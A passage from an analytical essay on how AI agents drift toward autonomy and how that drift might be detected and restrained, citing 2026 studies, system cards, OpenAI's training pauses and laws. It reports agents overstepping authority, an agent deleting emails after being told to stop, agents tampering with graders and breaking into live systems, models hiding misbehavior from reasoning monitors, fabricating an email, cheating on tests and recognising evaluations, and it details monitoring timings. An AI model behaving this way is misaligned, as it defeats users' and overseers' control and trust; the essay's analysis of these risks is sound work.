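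This supports written limits but also shows a weakness in them. Qu and colleagues suspect that the agent was matching its behavior to the text of the statement and had stopped working out the boundaries for itself. Real users rarely list everything they don't want, so an agent that passes a test with complete instructions may do much worse when someone types only "clean this up."

The word "design" can also suggest more control than developers have. Developers write down a goal and train a network toward it, rather than choosing each part as an engineer chooses the beams of a bridge. Training is itself a process that strengthens whatever earned a reward. The finished network may have learned something close to the goal or something that only looked close during training, and developers can't tell which from the written goal.

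A designed agent may also arrive in one large step, before anyone has experience with a less autonomous version. OpenAI ran into this with a model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model was "designed to work autonomously for very long periods of time," according to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's staff revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

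OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. It concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so companies need limited, monitored releases that they can roll back. OpenAI had planned a large step, but it released the result in small stages to protect itself.

A company that designs autonomy into its product can still release it gradually, but a company whose product has drifted toward autonomy has a harder time gaining the benefits of a specification. It has to write one, and if it then holds the product to that document, it has started designing. Planned autonomy therefore has a modest advantage, provided the company does release it gradually.

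### Models of what people's choices can select for

The economist Tyler Cowen was unimpressed by Hendrycks's paper because it contained no formal model. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked why someone who put the chance of doom above 80 percent had not built one. He wanted the model to include the simple assumptions that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and that people can use incentives to get good work out of an AI, as employers do with staff.

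*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model of competing families of AI systems that includes something like both selected and designed autonomy. The copies in a family share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all. In each generation, or cycle of training and deployment, a copy either spends part of its resources on a service to people or uses all of them to make more copies of itself. Lo and Zhao call the helpful choice aligned.

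Helping people slows the growth of a family of AI copies in normal years, but it can help the family survive bad ones. After a shared failure, people choose which copies to restore, and if they mostly choose the ones that helped them, helpful families survive better. Natural selection can then favor some helpfulness without any AI system in the model having to care about people or plan ahead.

When people offer rescue but no other reward, the share of helpful behavior that selection favors is

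*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and *c* is the fraction of its resources a copy gives up by helping. Targeting accuracy, *s*, is the chance that people rescue a helpful copy, and they rescue an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The AI family's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it, is *a*. A result below zero means selection favors no helpfulness at all.

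The table uses a 2 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent cost of helping.

| Targeting accuracy | Helpful share, no self-restoration | Helpful share, self-restoration at 10% of people's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

People therefore have to judge correctly more than about 85.5 percent of the time for selection to favor any helpfulness. If the AI family can restore itself with about a fifth of people's capacity, even perfect judgment isn't enough. Lo and Zhao use "autonomy" to mean this ability to recover without people, which is different from sending an email without approval.

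The outlook is much better if people also give extra resources in normal years to copies they judge helpful, which partly supports Cowen. Selection then favors complete helpfulness once the reward multiplied by (2*s* − 1) at least equals the resources a copy loses by being helpful. If people judge with 90 percent accuracy (*s* = 0.9) and a copy loses 10 percent of its normal resources by being helpful, a reward worth 12.5 percent of those resources is enough.

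Punishment is less reliable. Lo and Zhao add two more ways to respond to human control: an AI system can pay to look helpful, or pay to spread where people can't restrict it. Suppose real help costs 10 percent of growth, appearing helpful costs 15 percent and escaping costs 20 percent. People cut the growth of any system they judge unhelpful, but sometimes they misjudge. Their formulas give the following ranges:

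| Share of systems people misjudge | Cuts in growth that favor real help |
|---|---|
| 5% | Any cut above 11% |
| 10% | 12% to 56% |
| 20% | 16% to 28% |
| 30% | None |

Selfishness remains advantageous if the penalty is weak, but if it is severe, mistaken penalties set honest systems back so much that faking becomes the better strategy. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which developers penalized models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehavior instead of stopping.

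Good behavior may also fade when controls end. If helpful systems are copied 5 percent less than selfish ones in each generation and nobody rewards helping, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 percent of its starting value after 50 generations. People may also stop judging carefully, because the work falls on those who judge while everyone shares the benefit.

The model doesn't include companies or engineers, so it doesn't compare selection with design. Lo and Zhao also describe its thresholds as theoretical conditions, since nobody can yet measure most of the inputs. The model is most useful as a correction to the analogy with domestication. Breeders can tell a friendly dog from a fierce one, but control over reproduction does little good if the person in charge often picks the wrong animal. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which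 is discouraging, though that experiment did not measure targeting accuracy.

### What the agents of 2026 did

There is already plenty of evidence that agents exceed their instructions. Zhang and colleagues, at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, found an average overstepping rate of 19.2 percent, with a range of 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations they tested. They based the tasks on 44 real cases, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). In one case, an agent had permission to consult a developer forum but posted there under the user's name.

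Agents overstepped 23.5 percent of the time under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request, and 17.6 percent of the time under malicious instructions planted for them to find. Companies have worked hard to make agents resist attacks, so the lower rate may be a sign that such deliberate effort helps, though the two kinds of task may also have differed in other ways. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce overstepping. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less when it reasoned longer and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, but none of these differences was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

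*SNARE* (2026) found a nearly identical rate in coding, with unauthorized actions on 19.5 percent of harmless tasks. The match is probably a coincidence, since both projects looked for situations likely to provoke such actions, and neither rate describes everyday use. *SNARE* does suggest one way selection could contribute to unauthorized actions. Benchmarks that check only whether the task was completed give full credit to an agent that also overstepped its authorization, so a developer who picks checkpoints by those scores has no reason to reject that agent.

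Although real incidents are harder to count, some are easier to interpret. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without her approval and continued after she told it to stop. SmarterArticles reports that the instruction to wait had apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory because the inbox was so large.

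Yue had taken both recommended precautions. She had set a clear, correct limit and tried the same arrangement for weeks on a smaller test inbox. But the limit existed only as text that the agent could lose, and moving to a larger inbox was a bigger change than it seemed.

OpenAI has published more worrying cases. It attributes some of the trouble with its long-running model to persistence, which helps a model solve hard problems but gives it more chances to do something unwanted. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of an unwanted action in each hour of work, the chance is about 10 percent over 100 hours. That calculation assumes each hour is equally risky, but an agent that keeps trying after it runs out of permitted options may be riskier in its last hour than in its first.

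Lo and Zhao recount that in a separate OpenAI evaluation in 2026, about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and showed some deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, which makes such failures the hardest for users to select against.

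These incidents can't show whether design or selection is safer, because both can shape the same trait, as they did with persistence. OpenAI deliberately designed its model to work for a long time without giving up. Training then strengthened whatever habits helped the model finish, which may have included treating a restriction as another obstacle to overcome. The same behavior could come from a badly specified goal, a reward that ignored how the model got its result, or both.

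The test results also mix the effects of design and selection. Designers gave all the agents tools and wanted them to act over many steps. Training rewarded some behaviors over others, and companies chose which versions to release. An overstepping rate of 19.2 percent reflects all of these influences, plus anything unclear in the instructions.

Researchers could separate the causes by developing two copies of one base model until both finished the same share of tasks. They could train one copy toward a written statement of what it may do, and develop the other by repeatedly keeping whichever version users preferred. They could then give both copies Zhang and colleagues' 286 tasks and compare how often each stayed within its authority. Repeating the test with vaguer requests would show whether the first copy had learned the limits of its authority or only how to follow a list.

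## How gradual drift toward autonomy can be detected

Detecting a product's drift toward autonomy requires a record of how independently it used to work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides an early record, based on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

### Longer turns and fewer approvals

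Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

People also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

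Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when needed. That is plausible, because someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt. But not every interruption is a check on the agent. In 32 percent of interruptions, users were supplying missing context or corrections, and in 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

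### Why steady growth suggests more than capability

Claude Code's longest turns lengthened steadily across model releases. If capability alone determined how long it worked, they would have jumped with each new model and stayed roughly level in between, as capability does. Anthropic suggests that users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving. It concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were allowing them.

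A smooth increase in turn length could still come from more capable models, since people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. A cleaner test would follow users who stayed with one model for several months. If their turns kept getting longer, a better model could not be the reason.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. If the new users accounted for half of all turns but none of the very long ones, the top 0.1 percent of all turns would be the top 0.2 percent of existing users' turns. The measure would then fall even if existing users had not changed their behavior. Anthropic also suspects that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

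### Eight indicators

Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, partly because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. The table lists eight other indicators.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who has the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default permissions | What an agent may do before anyone changes a setting | Anyone who reads the documentation | Many users change the default |
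| Steps per human input | How much work follows each prompt | Developers, and customers for their own staff | Skilled users get more steps from the same agent |
| Clarifying-question rate | How often the agent stops to ask | Developers | Harder tasks raise it |
| Unrequested actions | Work that goes beyond the request | Developers and outside testers | Judges disagree about what a request covers |
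| Share of irreversible actions | How often a mistake would be permanent | Developers, in part | The share can fall while the number rises |
| Access granted | Which accounts, files and money the agent can reach | Customers and developers | An agent may never use its access |
| Wording of published system prompts | How the company tells the model to behave | The public, if the company publishes them | Training can change behavior while the wording stays the same |
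| Tests of overeager behavior | How often a model works around an obstacle without asking | Developers, who publish some results | Tests change, and models may recognize them |

Default permissions are the easiest to check, but they may have exceptions. For example, HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

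Anthropic reported in June that Claude Code took about ten actions per prompt on average, with about five for novices and twelve for experts. The figure rose to about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do. An increase in the average from ten to eleven could therefore mean that users had handed over more decisions, or only that more of them were experts. The June figures also leave out non-interactive use, where the most independent work may take place.

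The clarifying-question rate has a similar problem. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If people gave it harder work each month, it could ask more questions overall while becoming less likely to ask about any given task. Models also ask questions for different reasons. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was quicker to ask about the purpose of a potentially harmful request, which would raise a simple count of questions even if the model consulted people no more often about ordinary work.

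In February, only 0.8 percent of the actions taken by customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. As with the rate of harm from Claude Code, the total could rise even if the share fell. Anthropic also had to infer what was happening from individual actions, using a classifier, and could not tell whether some, such as financial trades, were real or simulated.

The same study found that 73 percent of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Even when a person is involved, they may not be checking what the AI does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved between 40 and 67 percent of the overreaching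 actions they saw in permission prompts, depending on how the system handled permissions. About a quarter of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said their attention to permissions was limited or had declined.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether they recover from the damage, instead of counting approval prompts. It also notes that an agent that asks for approval only after taking an irreversible step has merely notified the user.

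### Overeager behavior from one Claude model to the next

Readers can follow one indicator across several releases in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In one test, the model uses a simulated computer to attempt a task that can't be completed as intended, and Anthropic counts how often it works around the problem without asking. For example, when asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes made up the email and sent it.

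Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both came out in February 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. The table shows how often each model used a workaround, according to two summaries of the cards, *Section 4a* and *Claude Sonnet 4.6*.

| System prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged workarounds | 40.0% | 39.6% | 24.6% |
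| Discouraged workarounds | 31.6% | 20.6% | 3.8% |

In February, Anthropic's models seemed to be getting more overeager. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 was more overeager than earlier models even when told not to be, and then that Sonnet 4.6 was substantially more overeager by default, although changing the system prompt easily reduced the problem. By April, Mythos Preview did much better. A separate test of destructive actions showed steadier improvement, from 25 percent for Opus 4.5 to 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

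Yet the most common theme in Anthropic staff's feedback on the final Mythos Preview was that it kept working when it should have let a person step in. Staff may have given it harder work than they gave earlier models, or the test may cover too few situations. Either way, a falling test score doesn't mean that users will see less of the behavior.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that reckless use of tools fell significantly compared with Opus 4.8, but that the new model ignored explicit constraints about as often. The card has no separate section for the workaround test. A review of about 1.5 million training episodes found that the model frequently added unrequested fixes, tests and files. In one episode, a user asked only for an explanation of some code. The model found a bug, considered asking whether to fix it, then fixed it and added six tests. It told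 the user what it had done and offered to undo the changes. Anthropic did not publish a rate for such additions, so readers can't tell from the card whether they are becoming more common.

Even results from tests with the same name may not be comparable across cards. Anthropic also gives models impossible coding problems and counts how often they cheat. In February it reported that Opus 4.6 cheated on 23 percent of them when told not to, but in April it gave 37.5 percent for the same model. Mythos Preview's rate was 20 percent, which looks like a small improvement on the February figure but a drop of nearly half from the April one.

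Chance may explain part of the gap. The April rates for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests that each model made 40 attempts. If so, the 37.5 percent figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Anthropic's broader behavioral audit has also changed. Between February and July it grew from about 770 scenarios to 1,600, and a different model now judges the results, so scores from successive cards do not form a single series. Comparisons within a card are fair because Anthropic runs several earlier models through each new version of the audit.

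### How a changing mix of users can hide drift

Users' average permissiveness can fall even while every group of users becomes more permissive. Suppose a coding agent has equal numbers of sessions from new and experienced users, and then attracts many newcomers. If new users are less permissive than experienced ones, their larger share of sessions can lower the average.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
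| Auto-approval among new users | 20% | 22% |
| Auto-approval among experienced users | 40% | 44% |
| New users' share of sessions | 50% | 80% |
| Average auto-approval | 30% | 26% |

Both groups now use automatic approval more often, but the average has fallen by about 4 points. If the mix had stayed half and half, the average would have risen to 33 percent. A manager who looked only at the average would conclude that users had become more careful.

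The opposite error is also possible. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users stop using the product before their 750th session, 20 of the remaining 50 approve automatically. The rate has risen from 20 to 40 percent, as it did in Anthropic's data, although nobody has changed their behavior. That increase in Anthropic's data may well reflect growing trust, but comparing new and long-standing users can't prove it.

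Analysts should follow a fixed cohort, such as everyone who joined in the same month, and keep counting those who leave. Since any cohort gains experience over time, they should also compare different cohorts at the same stage. For example, they could compare the hundredth sessions of people who joined in January with those of people who joined in June.

Detecting drift also requires comparing models on the same work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, so a change in any average across sessions might reflect the new mix of tasks. Running old and new models on a fixed set of tasks, with the same instructions and tools, isolates the effect of the model.

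Fixed tests become less useful over time. Anthropic, for example, retired one security benchmark after its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Developers can keep results comparable over time by running the same models on both the old test and its replacement. They should also keep at least one much older model in the comparison so that the baseline doesn't shift.

### What outsiders can see

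Outsiders can read default settings, published prompts and system cards, but developers hold most of the data on real use. Customers can measure some of this use. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, combines Claude Code usage records with GitHub data to study how long agents work between human inputs.

The broadest public survey comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. It grades them on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, which runs from operator to observer:

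- Chat assistants mostly work at levels 1 to 3.
- Browser agents work at levels 4 and 5, with little opportunity for users to intervene partway through a task.
- Business agents are at levels 1 and 2 while people are setting them up, but often reach levels 3 to 5 once deployed.

The index also shows how little developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. They found outside testing for only three of the 30 agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. They relied on public information and correspondence, and did not test the agents.

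The AI Agent Index website states that autonomy levels are rising as releases accelerate. The index is weak evidence for this because it included only agents with at least level 2 autonomy, and its criteria changed substantially after the 2024 edition. It also predates Muse, Dots and Claude Code's auto mode. The next edition would be more useful for detecting drift if it assessed the same 30 products by the same criteria.

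Government evaluators can test a model before its release, but often only briefly. The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early version of Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card. It compared the model with two predecessors and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. But when shown a test conversation and a real one, Opus 4.6 identified the test 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.5. A model that recognizes tests may behave better in them than in real use, so test results could improve between releases while real behavior stays the same.

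Testing before release also can't show how people will use a model afterwards. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before giving the model wider access to its internal tools. The review missed the most concerning behaviors, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. Outside analyses based on system cards, such as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, depend on the developer to look for such behavior and report it.

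### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh list five properties that would let AI systems evolve outside human control, and they want regulators to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing safety checks. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run. Testing the original model would not show how such an agent had changed a week later.

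Under one proposal, developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records listing each version's prompts, memories, tools, reward models and settings. They could release a system only if it could not rent computing power or deploy itself without supervision, people could revoke each variant, and it passed shutdown tests specified in advance.

Most of these are yes-or-no conditions, so they are fairly easy to check but insensitive to gradual change. They also address a different danger from most of the drift described here. A company could let an agent send emails, then make purchases, then do both without approval, and the agent would still be unable to copy or modify itself. Lineage records would help in both cases, because an auditor could compare the current version with one from two years earlier.

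### Telling planned change from drift

When developers plan an increase in autonomy, they usually announce it on a known date and give a reason, and the data changes suddenly. Drift is more likely to appear as a gradual trend that no announcement explains, like the lengthening of Claude Code's longest turns in late 2025. Anthropic points out that autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together. A dated log of changes to each would therefore make such a trend easier to explain.

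*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the most orderly form of planned change, in which developers relax approval requirements when performance data show that an agent is reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default." The best evidence of such a plan is a document written before the change that states how much autonomy the company intends to give and what results would justify it. A reason published afterwards is weaker evidence, because a company can always find a reason for a change it has already made.

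The shape of the data can also mislead. A planned feature introduced over several months will produce a gradual slope, while one unannounced edit to a system prompt can cause a jump. The edit may also have effects nobody intended, as probably happened with ChatGPT's teasers.

Drift can also lead to a deliberate decision, as when users' permission rules helped persuade Anthropic to make auto mode the default. The new default makes later drift harder to detect, because leaving auto mode on is not the same choice as turning off approval prompts was in 2025. To keep its data comparable over time, Anthropic would have to report separately on people who chose their mode and people who never changed it.

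## What can hold selection for autonomy back

Once drift is detected, someone still has to act to stop it. An engineer can change a reward within hours, a company can halt its own training, and rival companies can agree on a common limit or a law can impose one. The broader measures cover more products but are slower and harder to put in place.

### Penalties, baselines and release reviews

Penalizing unwanted action is the fastest remedy, as Cursor showed when it changed Composer's reward, although that change made the agent act more. Engineers can penalize only behavior they have noticed and can measure, and they work for a company that wants the product to sell.

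A fixed baseline works against changes that are individually too small for anyone to object to, as the arithmetic for Claude Code showed. For example, a developer could set a minimum for how often its assistant asks for clarification on a standard set of vague requests. The developer could still lower the minimum to ship a version that falls short, but someone would have to propose and defend that.

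Release reviews help only if reviewers can turn down a version that users prefer. OpenAI promised to allow this after it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. For severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards. The company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions, so the safety group can object to a release but can't stop one by itself.

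The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern particular dangers, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The April 2025 version lists long-range autonomy only as a subject for research. An assistant could therefore become much more independent without crossing any threshold, provided it got no more dangerous in the areas OpenAI tracks.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026. On August 7, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, as did many other jobs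 involving Astra that had not yet moved to more secure systems.

OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections.

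In return, OpenAI got much wider monitoring. It had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest, but now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first suspicious activity.

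The monitors also read the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always accurately explain why a model acts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

The new safeguards failed within weeks. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. On October 23, it announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use, now with no internet access during frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier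 AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

OpenAI now halts a training job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide whether to give the order.

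The company also introduced reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI says it is still working toward that.

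The pauses changed how OpenAI trains its models, but there is little sign that they changed how independently its products act. A week after announcing the first pause, OpenAI let ChatGPT start work when an email arrived, and it launched Dots on September 29, two days before the second pause ended. These launches were consistent with the pauses, which were a response to models breaking out of test environments, not to what customers let their agents do. A shortage of computing power probably limited access to OpenAI's newest agents more than the pauses did. That month the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

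### Why restraint is hard for one company alone

A simple game shows the problem. Companies A and B sell similar agents, and each can either restrain its agent's autonomy or increase it. The numbers are invented yearly profits, with A's listed first.

| | B restrains | B pushes further |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A pushes further** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If developers A and B both limit their agents' autonomy, each earns a profit of 6. If only A does, customers move to B's more independent agent and A's profit falls to 2. If neither does, neither gains customers from the other, and accidents and lost trust reduce each developer's profit to 4. Whatever B does, A earns 2 more by giving its agent more autonomy, and the same holds for B. Both therefore do so, although each would earn more if both limited autonomy.

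Liability changes this if it costs a company more than the 2 it gains by pushing further. Suppose a company that pushes further has to pay 3 for the harm its agents do. If its rival holds back, the company now earns 5 instead of 8 by pushing further, which is less than the 6 it earns by holding back. If its rival pushes further, it earns 1 by doing the same and 2 by holding back, so holding back is better in both cases. But if victims can prove their case only half the time, the expected payment drops to 1.5, and both companies will push further again.

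A common rule works differently. It removes the two cells in which the companies make different choices, so they only have to compare 6 each with 4 each. The rule has to cover every company that could take their customers, because a company outside it would get the 8.

Companies that compete repeatedly may also hold back without a rule. If A holds back until B pushes further, and then pushes further itself in every later round, B gains 2 immediately by pushing further but loses 2 in every later round. Holding back is then worthwhile for B if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if A notices what B has changed, which is easy for a public default setting and much harder for a reward used in training.

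The game also assumes that customers will switch companies to get a more autonomous AI system. If they won't, a company loses little by limiting its system's autonomy. The tiny number of purchases made through agents suggests that this is the case for meals and taxis. Programmers seem much more likely to switch.

Companies have behaved roughly as the game predicts. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. OpenAI paused alone but afterwards asked for shared rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and that OpenAI's own pause hurt its competitive position,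 according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Their proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or how a lab would show that it had met the conditions for passing it.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Anthropic's chief executive published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on the same day. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. The legislation would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

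Anthropic adopted a shorter wait on its own. It will hold a new frontier model back for 14 days before using it to improve the next, and it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 is expected from the game, since a company risks less by waiting longer when its rivals have to wait too. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the shorter wait. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what restraint costs.

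The waiting period applies to AI that helps build AI. It would not have delayed auto mode or Dots, which gave existing models more freedom. A company could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of slightly stronger models, if the law compared each one only with the last.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, had drawn similar criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives are driving a dangerous race. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down, and asks whether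 the industry should police itself at all. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Whether the plan favors Anthropic depends on the part in question. Testing and inspection cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. At $20 million a year, they would take 20 percent of revenue from a company that earns $100 million and 0.2 percent from one that earns $10 billion. But a waiting period most hurts the company with the strongest model and gives the others time to catch up.

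Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui. A week later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

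The subscribers' complaint has some logic. In the game, an agreement raises both companies' profits from 4 to 6, just as a price-fixing cartel raises its members' profits. It is impossible to tell from the profits alone whether customers gained safer agents or only lost better ones. A law avoids most of this difficulty because companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other.

### What the laws require

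Four laws come closest to regulating the drift described here.

| Law | Main requirements | Baseline for judging change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk systems; risk assessment for the most capable general-purpose models | The original assessment, or the last report |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework; a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model; notice of critical incidents within 15 days | Left to the company |
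| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework; notice of critical incidents within 72 hours | Left to the company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Possibly the previous audit |

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, come closest to checking cumulative change. People must be able to oversee, override and stop these systems. The provider must also repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification," which the act defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This gives regulators the fixed baseline that the process for clearing hip implants lacked. But the definition refers to a single change, so it is unclear whether ten minor changes would count together. Providers can also exempt changes to a system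 that keeps learning by planning them in advance. Most coding agents and personal assistants are not high-risk under the act.

The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. The act lists a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools among the criteria for deciding whether it poses a "systemic" risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the European and Californian rules, covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal use in which a model might get around oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. These reviews could catch the combined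 effect of many small updates, but if each one measures change only from the previous report, gradual change across several reports could still go unnoticed.

California's law is aimed at much larger disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A thousand separate accidents with agents, each causing $2 million in damage, would total $2 billion, but none would reach the damage threshold.

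The state laws could still produce useful evidence. If an Illinois auditor ran the same tests every year and compared the results with the first year's, the audits would show how much an agent's behavior had changed. But none of the four laws requires a company to report how much its products do without approval, or how that has changed since launch.

### What restraint might cost

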